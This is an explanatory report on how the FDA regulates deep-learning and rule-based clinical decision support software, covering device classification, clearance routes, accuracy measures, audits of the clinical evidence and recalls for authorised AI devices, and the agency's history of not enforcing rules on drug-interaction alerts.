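# Deep learning and rule-based decision support in medicine: what the FDA reviews, what it exempts and what evidence it asks for

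## How the FDA regulates medical software

Clinical decision support software gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists information or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings that two drugs on an order interact harmfully or reminders that a vaccination is due. These programs apply rules written by people. A newer kind uses deep learning, a form of machine learning in which a neural network with many layers learns from examples which features of the data matter. Researchers have often reported high accuracy for deep-learning systems on X-rays, eye photographs and heart tracings. Yet for years few such systems could legally be sold in the United States, while most hospitals used rule-based alerts.

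The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs, medical devices and much of the food supply. Authorised AI systems are no longer scarce. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026. Whether a product must go through FDA review, what evidence the review demands and whether the product helps patients are separate questions, so differences in how the FDA treats rule-based software and neural networks don't show that it trusts one and distrusts the other. A product can pass review before anyone has shown that it helps patients, and some products that the FDA never reviewed may help them considerably.

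### A rule and a network

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The ordering software pairs the new drug's code with each code on the patient's medication list and searches for those pairs in a table that pharmacists have compiled. The table includes this pair, so the software warns the doctor that the antibiotic can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The same two codes produce the same warning every time. A doctor who doubts the warning can look up the table entry and the studies behind it, and a pharmacist who disagrees with it can reword it. But the software gives no warning for a pair that nobody has entered, and it warns even when the doctor has already lowered the warfarin dose, unless someone adds a rule for that too.

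Suppose a patient arrives short of breath, and a neural network checks the chest X-ray for a collapsed lung. The software reads the image as a grid of perhaps a million brightness values. The first layer multiplies each small patch of the grid by sets of numbers called weights and adds up the results, producing new grids in which features such as edges stand out. The next layer does the same to those grids. After dozens of layers, the network outputs a single number between 0 and 1, say 0.83. This is above the manufacturer's threshold of 0.60, so the software flags the X-ray and moves it up the radiologist's queue.

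The developers trained the network on thousands of X-rays that radiologists had labelled as showing a collapsed lung or not. They measured how far each output was from its label, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusted millions of weights to reduce the error. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so there is no rule to look up that explains the score of 0.83. Developers can draw a heat map of the areas that moved the score most, but it doesn't explain why those areas mattered. The network may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies the disease in the training images. Chest drains are the standard worry here, because doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung. A network that in effect detects drains would do well on old X-rays and badly on the untreated patients who need it. One safeguard is external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods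 that its developers did not use to build it.

### When software becomes a medical device

The legal definition of a medical device, which the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces, covers any instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. It also covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body, provided they do not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism, as drugs do. Software intended for these purposes is a device unless a statute excludes it, as a 2016 law did for some decision support software.

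Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) gives the example of a phone app that switches on a light. The app is not a device if its maker sells it for general lighting. If the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients, its intended use resembles that of an ophthalmoscope, a conventional medical device for looking into the eye. The platform does not matter, so the FDA treats a phone app that interprets heart tracings like a desktop program that does the same.

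A company's declaration alone does not settle a product's intended use. Under the *Labeling* part of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a firm's claims, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution may show intent. However, a firm's knowledge that doctors use its authorised device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use.

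WHOOP, a company that sells a fitness wristband, offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. After one calibration with an ordinary cuff, it estimated the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. In July 2025 the FDA sent the company a warning letter, which SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reprints. WHOOP maintained that the feature served wellness and did not diagnose anything. The FDA answered that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, that the feature's green, yellow and orange gauge also suggested a diagnostic use, and that disclaimers could not outweigh the design. The accuracy of the estimates was not in dispute. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance on wellness products. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains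 that non-invasive products that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as wellness products if their intended use is strictly wellness and they meet other conditions. WHOOP changed the product and its labelling, and the FDA wrote that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, and it can apply to a product that still meets the legal definition of a device.

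The drug-pair table and the X-ray network both have a medical purpose, so both would meet the basic definition of a device. The 2016 exemption can cover the table but not the network, because it excludes software that analyses a medical image. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats even taking measurements on an image as analysis. A program with a single handwritten rule, which measured the heart on a chest X-ray and flagged any that took up more than half the width of the chest, would therefore be a device too. The law classifies software by purpose and input, but the result often matches the division between the two techniques, because deep learning has had its greatest successes on images and signals, while handwritten rules suit drug lists and laboratory values.

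### Risk classes and routes to market

Once a product is a device, its maker's obligations depend largely on the risk it poses. Class I covers the least risky devices, such as tongue depressors and elastic bandages. Their makers must follow general controls, which include registering with the FDA, labelling honestly and reporting injuries. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, such as dialysis equipment and many catheters. The FDA can add special controls for these, including performance standards, patient registries and particular labelling (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*). Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as mechanical heart valves. According to FDA training slides by Piermatteo, *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, 35% of devices are in Class I, 53% in Class II and 9% in Class III, and the rest are unclassified.

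A device's technology can still affect its class. Piermatteo gives the example of a manual stethoscope, which is in Class I and needs no FDA review before sale, and an electronic one, which is in Class II and needs review. Software that is a device by itself, without hardware, is typically in Class II, according to *The Regulation of Medical AI* (Stern, 2022).

Most Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The applicant picks a predicate, an earlier legally marketed device, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. In Stern's account, the two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the applicant's data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one. According to the FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices*,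 the predicate can be a product that has left the market or one that dates from before May 1976, when the modern device law took effect. It doesn't have to contain AI. Alshahrani cites work by Muehlematter and colleagues, who traced the predicates of many cleared AI devices back to products that had none.

The law automatically puts new types of device, those with no predicate, in Class III, even if their risks are mild. Devices of low or moderate risk can get a lower classification through the De Novo route. The applicant must show that general controls, with special controls if needed, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* calls for clinical data only "if applicable". Granting a request creates a new device type, usually with special controls, and competitors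 can then apply for 510(k) clearance using the first product as their predicate. If the FDA declines the request, the device stays in Class III and off the market.

Premarket approval, or PMA, is the route for Class III devices and the most demanding one. The applicant must prove with what the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* calls "valid scientific evidence" that the device itself is safe and effective, without relying on a predicate. The application has a section on laboratory tests and another on clinical investigations, which includes study protocols, complications and data from every subject.

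The FDA *approves* devices only through this last route, premarket approval. It *clears* a 510(k) device and *grants* a De Novo request, and "authorised" covers all three. The FDA has a consumer page on the phrase "FDA approved", partly because marketers use it so freely. Calling a cleared device approved can be unlawful. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* (2012), clearance "does not in any way denote official approval of the device", and a company that gives the impression that it does has misbranded its product. Premarket approvals made up 21 (1.3%) of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted. Calling an AI product "FDA-approved" is therefore nearly always wrong, and it suggests that the maker directly proved the product safe and effective, which it probably never had to do.

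### What the accuracy figures mean

Applicants and the researchers who test such software report its accuracy using a few standard measures. Suppose the X-ray network analyzes X-rays from 1,000 emergency patients, 50 of whom have a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the X-ray | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Software does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
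| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the software flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A doctor looking at a flagged X-ray wants to know how likely the patient is to be sick. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are therefore false alarms, even though most people would describe the software as 90% accurate.

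The positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had a collapsed lung, the same software would flag 9 of them along with 99 patients without one, and the value would drop to about 8%. If 300 had one, it would rise to 79%. A model can therefore perform very well on a test set in which half the patients are sick and still produce mostly false alarms on a ward where few patients have the disease.

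Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the software might catch 48 of the 50 sick patients but flag 190 healthy ones. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. The 50 sick and 950 healthy patients form 47,500 pairs, and an AUC of 0.95 means that the sick patient has the higher score in about 45,000 of them. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but doctors use one threshold at a time. When a disease is rare, a model with a high AUC can still have a poor positive predictive value.

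### Kinds of study

The same figures can come from very different studies. In a retrospective accuracy test, researchers run the software on stored records whose correct answers they already know. This is a quick, inexpensive and good first check. But whoever chose the records may have left out blurred images and doubtful cases, and no doctor acted on the output. According to Alshahrani, Wu and colleagues showed that evaluations of authorised AI devices were mostly retrospective and single-site.

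A reader study tests how doctors perform with the software. A group of radiologists might read the same 200 X-rays with and without it, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The comparison can show whether the software makes doctors more accurate or faster, and whether it misleads them. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), and a doctor may drop a correct reading because the software did not flag the image. But the readers are volunteers looking at old images with no patient waiting, and the set often includes far more disease than they would see on a normal working day.

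In a prospective study, researchers fix the software, the threshold and the measure of success in advance, then enrol patients as they arrive. The results include poor images, patients who are difficult to examine and mistakes by staff using the camera. Such a study can show that the software is accurate in real use, but accuracy alone does not show that patients benefit. A correct flag does not help them if the doctor had already spotted the problem, or if the treatment comes too late or does not work.

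Finding out whether medical software improves patients' health requires comparing patients, and a randomised trial is the most reliable way to do that. Researchers randomly assign patients, or whole wards, to care with or without the software, then compare deaths, complications or days in hospital. Because the groups are formed at random, a difference larger than chance would produce is very likely due to the software. Such trials are slow and expensive, and the FDA does not generally require one for 510(k) clearance, the usual route for AI products.

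A company whose product needs no authorisation does not have to give the FDA any of this evidence before selling it. The FDA cautions that most Class I devices and some Class II devices may be missing from its databases of authorisations because they are exempt from review, and there is no reason to list software that falls outside the device definition. The drug-pair warning could be used in every hospital in the country without being listed. A count of authorised AI devices therefore may not reflect the software that doctors use.

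## The FDA's list of AI devices and the evidence behind it

In 2020 the FDA had no public list of the AI devices it had authorised. For *The state of artificial intelligence-based FDA-approved medical devices and algorithms*, Benjamens, Dhunnoo and Meskó (2020) searched the web for announcements of authorised products and checked each one against the FDA's website. They counted a product if the agency, the company or another public source had described it with a term such as "machine learning", "deep neural networks" or "AI". They found 64. For 35 of these, the FDA's announcement contained no such term. Of the other 29 announcements, twelve mentioned deep learning or a deep or convolutional neural network. They also counted 12,422 papers on AI in life science journals in 2019. They described the FDA's rigorous review as a barrier to bringing AI into medicine.

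Their total was too low, but the FDA had not yet published its own list. That list initially had 343 devices, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA releases database of 343 authorized AI-powered medical devices*. The agency has since added old devices as well as new ones. The first version went back to March 1997, and the current one goes back to September 1995. The version that Alshahrani analysed includes 232 authorisations from before 2020.

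Part of the difference between 64 and 232 comes from how devices are counted. The 232 include 31 scanners and other imaging machines with AI features, and an updated product gets a second entry if the FDA authorises the update separately. Without the imaging machines, and if repeats occur at the list's average rate, about 150 products remain, more than twice what the 2020 review found. Some of the older ones probably came out before companies advertised such software as AI. Authorised AI was therefore more common in 2020 than it appeared, although 150 products in 25 years is not many.

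### Growth and specialties

The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016, 114 in 2020, 235 in 2024 and 335 in 2025. Alshahrani estimates that the annual number grew by an average of 35.3% a year over that decade, a rate that doubles it about every 2.3 years. Three in five entries on the list date from 2023 or later.

Growth may since have slowed. The agency authorised 181 devices in the first half of 2026, 3% more than the 176 in the first half of 2025. Alshahrani treats the 2026 figure as provisional because the FDA adds a device to the list only after publishing its decision summary, which can take months. Late additions have been few, though. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, downloaded the list in March 2026 and counted 331 authorisations for 2025, only four fewer than Alshahrani found in October. Even so, half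 a year is too short to show that growth has levelled off.

Each device goes to a review panel that corresponds roughly to a medical specialty. The radiology panel handled 1,230 of the 1,614 entries (76.2%), the cardiovascular panel 154 and the neurology panel 73. Ophthalmology and pathology have ten entries each, and obstetrics and gynaecology has five. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found no devices under a psychiatric panel up to the end of 2025, but note that a mental health product may have gone to a different panel.

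Radiology had a head start because hospitals store scans in a standard digital format, which lets developers assemble large training sets from several sites, and because many radiological tasks are easy to define. The first radiology product on the list, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, dates from 1998, and later applicants could use it or its successors as predicates. About 98.5% of radiology entries came through 510(k) clearance, compared with 88.8% in all other specialties combined and 96.2% for the whole list. A few De Novo grants made many of the later clearances possible.

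Radiology's share of authorisations peaked at 85.7% in 2020–2022 and has been 76.8% since then, as more companies brought out software for other uses, such as spotting polyps during colonoscopy, guiding surgical instruments or testing for sleep apnoea at home. Lee and Youn linked the change to the kind of company, finding that the odds that an authorisation fell outside radiology were about five times as high for a start-up as for a large, long-established manufacturer. Companies that already sell scanners have an obvious reason to add AI to them.

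Few of these products look at a scan and name the disease. Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, reports on a team led by Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, which sorted the 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024, covering 736 separate devices, by function and input. About 86% of the devices analysed data, while the rest helped to produce it, for example by sharpening an image. Of the devices that analysed data, 65% outlined or measured something, such as the volume of an organ, and 12.9% sorted cases by urgency. Three other groups, which detected abnormalities, suggested a diagnosis or did both, each made up less than 8%.

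Lotter's team found that only three of 736 devices used data from electronic health records, such as treatments and vital signs. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (2026) puts 380 of 1,357 FDA entries (28.0%) under clinical decision support and prediction. Both findings can be right because the second classification is based on what the software does, so a program that predicts a patient's risk from a scan could fall into that category without using the patient's record.

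The authorised devices on the FDA's list almost never use the data that drug-interaction warnings and vaccination reminders rely on, so most of them do a different job from the rule-based alerts in hospitals.

### What one entry stands for

The figure of 1,614 is the number of authorisations, and one product can have several. Alshahrani merged entries with the same manufacturer and product name, which left 1,195 devices, though this count is approximate because the merging relied on names. Aidoc, whose software alerts radiologists to urgent scans, has 35 entries for six products, mostly because it obtained separate clearances as it extended the software to new findings.

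About a quarter of the entries (399) are imaging systems, mainly ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance machines. The AI in them typically reduces noise, reconstructs the image, positions the patient or takes a measurement. Seven large manufacturers, including GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers and Philips, hold 288 of these entries. So a hospital that replaces an old CT scanner may acquire an "AI-enabled device" without deciding to use AI, and its doctors may never see a separate output from the AI.

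The list is also incomplete, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explains that the agency finds entries mainly by searching for AI-related terms in its decision summaries and device classifications. A product may be missing if the company's public summary avoids those terms, which is much the same problem that the reviewers met in 2020. The agency now encourages applicants to mention AI in their summaries to make such products easier to identify.

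The list also does not give a total for deep learning. Each entry records only the date, submission number, device name, company, review panel and product code, not the technique. Forty-two entries date from before 2016, when few medical devices used deep learning, and some later products use simpler forms of machine learning. Deep learning probably accounts for a large share of recent entries, because many of them analyse images, but the list alone is not enough to work out the share.

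The list also contains no sales figures. Some of the 1,195 devices may be in hundreds of hospitals and others in none.

### Papers and products

Estimates of how much research there is on medical AI depend heavily on the search terms. *Research on artificial intelligence, machine and deep learning in medicine* (2025) counted 435 articles for 2017 and 9,218 for 2022 in Web of Science, a bibliographic database. Benjamens and colleagues had already counted more than that for 2019. By either count, journals publish thousands of such articles a year, and the FDA authorises a few hundred devices.

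Many of those articles have nothing to do with a possible product. Chen, Li and Lin (2026) tried to separate the ones that do in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*. They started with 296,499 articles on AI from 1998 to January 2024 in MEDLINE, an index of biomedical journals. A language model trained to sort abstracts picked out 6,188 articles about models meant to inform decisions on patients. A second classifier narrowed these to 510, about one in twelve, in which the model had regulatory approval or was already in use in clinics. Only 171 of the 510 reported enough about the patients and the results for analysis.

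According to Alshahrani's annual figures, the FDA's list had 863 authorisations by the end of 2023, or about one for every seven of the 6,188 articles. This makes the gap between research and products look much smaller than a comparison with 296,499 papers does. The comparison is rough because several papers may describe one model, much of the research comes from outside the United States, and a company can obtain clearance without publishing in a journal. Neither figure includes applications that the FDA refused or companies withdrew, so the gap can't show how many products the agency kept off the market.

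Another reason so few models become products may be that most researchers test a model on data from the same hospitals whose data they used to build it. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* (2026) covers 40 studies of software that finds fractures. In 11 of them the researchers tested the model on data from an outside institution, and in one they tested it prospectively. For rare diseases in children, *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026) reports external validation in 21 of 81 studies and a prospective part in 12.

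The share of studies with external validation varies between fields. None of the 22 studies in *Machine learning and deep learning for diagnosis of endometriosis* (2026) had independent external validation, although seven drew patients from several centres and three were prospective. *Artificial intelligence in spine care* (2026) reports external validation in 53% of studies, and in many of these the model performed worse on the external data than on the internal data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) required results on both internal and external data, and only six studies from 2022 to 2025 met its criteria, all of them retrospective.

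A model can lose so much accuracy in a new place that it loses its advantage over practitioners. In the 171 studies that Chen and colleagues analysed, models averaged 81.7% accuracy, and the doctors or other practitioners who judged the same cases averaged 77.8%. When researchers tested a model in the country or city where its developers built it, the averages were 82.9% for models and 77.3% for practitioners. When they tested it elsewhere, the models averaged 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. These averages mix very different diseases and tasks, and accuracy is a crude measure when a disease is rare. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about a high score from a single hospital. The 510 studies of models in use are also few for a field this size.

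### Clinical evidence in the public record

In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public information on all 903 AI devices listed up to August 2024. They recorded whether each manufacturer had reported a clinical performance study and how the study was done. These studies could be anything from a test on stored records to a randomised trial.

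| Clinical performance study in the public record | Devices | Share of 903 |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | 12 | 1.3% |
| Prospective, not randomised | 41 | 4.5% |
| Retrospective | 193 | 21.4% |
| Study reported, design not given | 259 | 28.7% |
| Manufacturer stated that there was no study | 218 | 24.1% |
| No information either way | 180 | 19.9% |

Even when manufacturers reported a study, they often gave few details. Of the 505 devices with a reported study, 183 had a published sensitivity, 176 a specificity and 82 an AUC. Manufacturers gave separate information for men and women for 145 devices and for different age groups for 117. Most of the devices with published figures scored above 0.80, but a few had a high AUC and a very low sensitivity or specificity. This can happen when a model ranks patients well but the manufacturer sets a poor threshold.

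The 218 devices without a clinical study are hard to judge as a group because the count doesn't separate products that need one from products that can be tested well in a laboratory. A company that adds noise reduction to a CT scanner can scan a test object with known contents and measure whether small details remain visible, which may give the FDA more information than a study of a few dozen patients would. A laboratory test would clearly not be enough for software that tells a doctor which patients may be having a stroke.

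Evidence that a device improves patients' health is much scarcer. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the devices authorised up to December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from links in the FDA's summary pages, searched for publications from those trials, and ran an automated search of the medical literature for device names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They could link 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication.

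In three of the 34 trials, the main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, stroke or the ability to carry out daily activities. In 28 it was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure, and in three it was a hospital process such as workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people. In radiology, the specialty with by far the most devices, Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials for three of 1,059 devices.

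Abulibdeh and colleagues' figure of 34 is almost certainly too low as a count of devices with prospective evidence. Windecker and colleagues had already found 53 devices with a prospective or randomised study, on a shorter and older list, because they counted any study in the summary and not only registered trials with a working link. The search by Abulibdeh and colleagues could also have missed a trial that a university hospital ran after the device came on the market, if the organisers used another name for the product. On the other hand, Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 trials as prospective in the text but class four of them as retrospective in a table. Their figure of three is also a minimum, but even if they had missed nine out of every ten such trials, the true share would still be about 2%.

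How alarming that share is depends on what one thinks a cleared device has to prove. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that 510(k) clearance lets gaps in the evidence pass from one product to the next, because the predicate may have had little testing, and they compare this unfavourably with the trials that new drugs need. They also blame incentives, arguing that investors reward start-ups for clearance, insurers pay for cleared products without asking for proof of benefit, and small companies may not be able to afford trials. They did not measure the effect of any of these factors.

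Alshahrani is less concerned about the route itself, noting that 510(k) clearance is standard for all kinds of moderate-risk devices, so its dominance among AI products is not by itself a sign of weak oversight. This argument has merit, since nobody expects a new ultrasound machine to lower the death rate in a trial before a hospital can buy it. It is weakest for products that guide treatment, where a wrong output can do harm and even a correct one may make no difference. Lotter told Carey he hoped his team's classification would shift the debate from how to validate AI in general to what evidence is appropriate for each application, and a single percentage for all 1,357 devices doesn't help much with that question.

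### Recalls

If thin evidence before authorisation let faulty products through, one might expect more recalls among the least-tested devices. In a recall, a company takes a product back or corrects it, often with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 (6.3%).

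The researchers counted each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, which gave 182 recall events for these 60 devices. Companies attributed 109 of the events to errors in diagnosis or measurement and 44 to delays or loss of function. The recall came within a year of clearance in 43.4% of the events, about twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for company type, clearance period and specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

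The same analysis gives reasons to doubt that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. They may rush products out, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but they may also have more customers to notice faults and larger departments to deal with them. Also, 27 of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which are hard to blame on an algorithm, since a company would recall a scanner for an overheating part whether or not it contained AI.

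Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which matters a great deal here. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did, using the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had catalogued, 43 of which had been recalled. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the products that combined software with a physical device, but only 2.1% of those that were software alone. If makers of physical devices also tend to rely on laboratory tests, devices without a clinical study could be recalled more often even if the lack of a study caused none of the recalls.

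Before adjustment for other characteristics, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices for which they had reported no clinical study, 7.2% of those with no information and 2.6% of those with a study. Ren and colleagues then modelled the time from authorisation to recall, adjusting for hardware, specialty, reported problems and other characteristics. In this model, devices with missing information had 1.39 times the hazard, or rate, of recall of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52. The data are thus compatible with a somewhat lower rate of recall, no difference or a rate more than three times as high.

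Ren and colleagues nevertheless report an association, because they had decided to accept one whenever the model gave at least an 80% probability that the hazard was higher. Most medical journals apply a stricter standard to such claims. The estimates are also imprecise, because the study had only 43 recalled devices from which to estimate the effects of more than 30 characteristics. For a typical radiology product with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 3.69% with a clinical study (interval 1.15% to 12.67%) and 4.91% without one (1.63% to 16.81%). These intervals overlap almost completely. For a device with no study and a European safety notice about how people used it, the estimate was 48.8% (9.8% to 98.3%).

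The choice of characteristics may also have distorted the result in both directions. If poor testing leads to problems in use and these lead to recalls, adjusting for reported problems hides part of the effect of poor testing. The European notices are flawed as a predictor because manufacturers issue them to announce corrective action, so a notice and a recall may record the same event. Both studies suggest that recalls are more common where there is less public evidence, but neither shows how much of the difference better studies would remove.

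### What the public summaries leave out

All four audits depend on what the FDA publishes, but the agency warns on its page about the list that the public summaries leave out most of what an applicant may submit. It also states that it has reviewed every listed device for safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies suited the device's purpose and technology. The 180 devices with no information in Windecker and colleagues' table may therefore include some with good clinical studies in the confidential file, and any of the 259 studies of unknown design could have been prospective. When Lee and colleagues put a device in the group without validation, they knew only that its public summary mentioned none.

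An audit of this kind cannot show that the FDA cleared a device without adequate evidence. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the agency also monitors devices after authorisation, through reports that the public does not fully see. The summaries also don't cover what happened later, and a company or hospital may run its best study once the product is in use.

Confidentiality explains some gaps in the public record better than others. A company has little reason to publicise a routine accuracy test and may not want competitors to see the details, so accuracy data may be missing partly because companies haven't disclosed it. But a company would want to advertise a trial that showed fewer deaths or strokes. If dozens of companies had such results, they would probably appear in journals and sales brochures, whatever the FDA chose to publish. The public record contains almost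 no data on patient outcomes, probably because few companies have such results. A hospital that wants to know how a cleared product performed in women, in patients over 75 or on its own model of scanner will often have to ask the manufacturer.

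## Drug-interaction alerts and the rule-based software the FDA left alone

The doctor who orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin sees only the last step of the software's check for interactions.

### From the order to the warning

When the doctor picks the antibiotic from a menu, the ordering software looks it up in a knowledge base, a large database of facts about drugs. The software uses the knowledge base to identify the active ingredients in the antibiotic and in every drug on the patient's list, so one rule can cover every brand, strength and liquid form of both drugs. If a rule matches, the software retrieves its record, which typically contains a severity level, a short explanation, references and advice. For this pair, the advice would be to choose another antibiotic or check the patient's blood clotting within a few days.

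Publishers of knowledge bases usually grade interactions by severity, from minor to contraindicated, and each hospital decides what its software does at each level. It might block the order for the worst pairs, interrupt the doctor with a warning window for the next level down and show nothing for the rest. Warfarin with this antibiotic usually ranks high enough for a window. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, often after choosing a reason such as "will monitor" from a short list. If the doctor overrides the warning, the order goes to a pharmacist, whose software usually repeats the check.

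Most hospitals subscribe to a commercial knowledge base, such as First Databank, Medi-Span, Micromedex or Multum, instead of writing their own interaction rules. The vendor's staff read drug labels and new studies and send regular updates. A committee of the hospital's doctors and pharmacists can then change the severity of warnings or switch them off. Hospital staff more often write the reminders that depend on local practice, such as a prompt for an overdue blood test.

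The publishers disagree widely about which drug pairs need a rule. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of potential drug-drug interactions in clinical decision support*, found 8.6 million interacting pairs of products in First Databank, Micromedex and Multum combined. Only 5% of the pairs were in all three, and 79% were in just one. When the researchers ran the same prescriptions through each, First Databank would have produced 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, Multum 84 and Micromedex 145. A doctor who moves to a hospital that uses a different database may therefore see several times as many warnings for the same prescribing. All three covered nearly all of a federal list of the most dangerous interactions, so the disagreement mostly concerns lesser risks.

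Nearly every US hospital has the software to run these checks. Under a 2009 law, the federal government paid hospitals to adopt certified electronic health records, and to qualify for the money they had to turn on checks for drug interactions and allergies. By 2021, 96% of non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified record system, according to the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme. This figure doesn't measure how well the alerts work.

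### "Competent human intervention"

Rule-based medical software is older than the FDA's policy on it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (Hadweh, Niset and colleagues, 2025) describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that used if-then rules to recommend antibiotics for severe infections. Few such programs were widely used in clinical practice, but they raised the question of who is responsible when a computer gives medical advice.

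The FDA first set out a general policy on software in a 1987 draft. According to *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics*, the agency proposed to exempt four kinds of software from registration, listing and premarket notification: general-purpose products, products that licensed practitioners made for their own practice, products for teaching and non-clinical research, and products that left room for "competent human intervention". The maker of a product that excluded such intervention would have to notify the FDA before selling it. A second draft in 1989 repeated the policy.

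*Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's explanation that the exemption was for systems meant to involve "competent human intervention before any impact on human health occurs", for example where a clinician could use judgement and experience to check the output. An interaction alert fits this description well because nothing happens to the patient until the doctor acts, and both the doctor and the pharmacist know enough about drugs to question the warning. A program that changed an infusion pump's rate by itself would not fit.

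The idea is less clear for software that reads images. A radiologist can also disagree with a program that marks mammograms, yet the FDA reviewed the mammography software that it authorised in 1998, so having a qualified person involved was evidently not enough. The harder problem is whether that person can check how the program reached its result. *Genetic database software as medical devices* cites the lawyers Senger and O'Leary for the view that increasingly inscrutable algorithms erode the exemption, because the people reviewing the results cannot meaningfully second-guess them.

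The policy never got beyond a draft. In its guidance on mobile apps, the FDA explains that it withdrew the draft in 2005 because software products had become so numerous and complex since 1989 that the draft no longer covered the issues. The agency's published list of guidance in January 2005 showed the policy as both current and withdrawn, and in February the agency published a correction confirming the withdrawal.

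MD+DI's *Advancing Technologies Put Device Software on the Fast Track* describes a more detailed policy the FDA had proposed, which would have set three tiers of risk and considered how clear the software's algorithm was. The FDA has never issued an overarching software policy. From 2005 there was no written exemption for software that a competent person could check, but the legal definition of a device was still broad enough to include an interaction alert.

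### Authority without enforcement

In February 2010 Jeffrey Shuren, the director of the FDA's device centre, told a government hearing that health information technology included medical devices and that the agency had "largely refrained from enforcing" its requirements for them. MobiHealthNews' *Washington signals possible FDA regulation of mHealth* reports that the FDA had received 260 voluntary reports of malfunctions that could harm patients, including 44 involving injuries and six involving deaths. Shuren warned that these might be "only the tip of the iceberg", according to the Center for Public Integrity's *FDA considers regulating safety of electronic health systems* (2010).

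By December the count had reached about 370 reports. In a statement to a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy, Shuren (2010) attributed most of these events to causes such as poor connections between systems, user error, design flaws and inadequate testing. The reports show that the FDA knew of safety problems when it chose not to enforce its rules, but they can't be used to estimate how often interaction alerts caused harm, because they concern all kinds of health information technology and nobody knew how many events went unreported.

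The agency did enforce device requirements for some simple software. Shuren named drug dose calculators and ovulation calculators among the decision support products that it regulated as devices. It exercised enforcement discretion for electronic health records, which typically contain the interaction alerts. He also told the committee that the FDA was developing a regulation on clinical decision support, but the agency never issued one.

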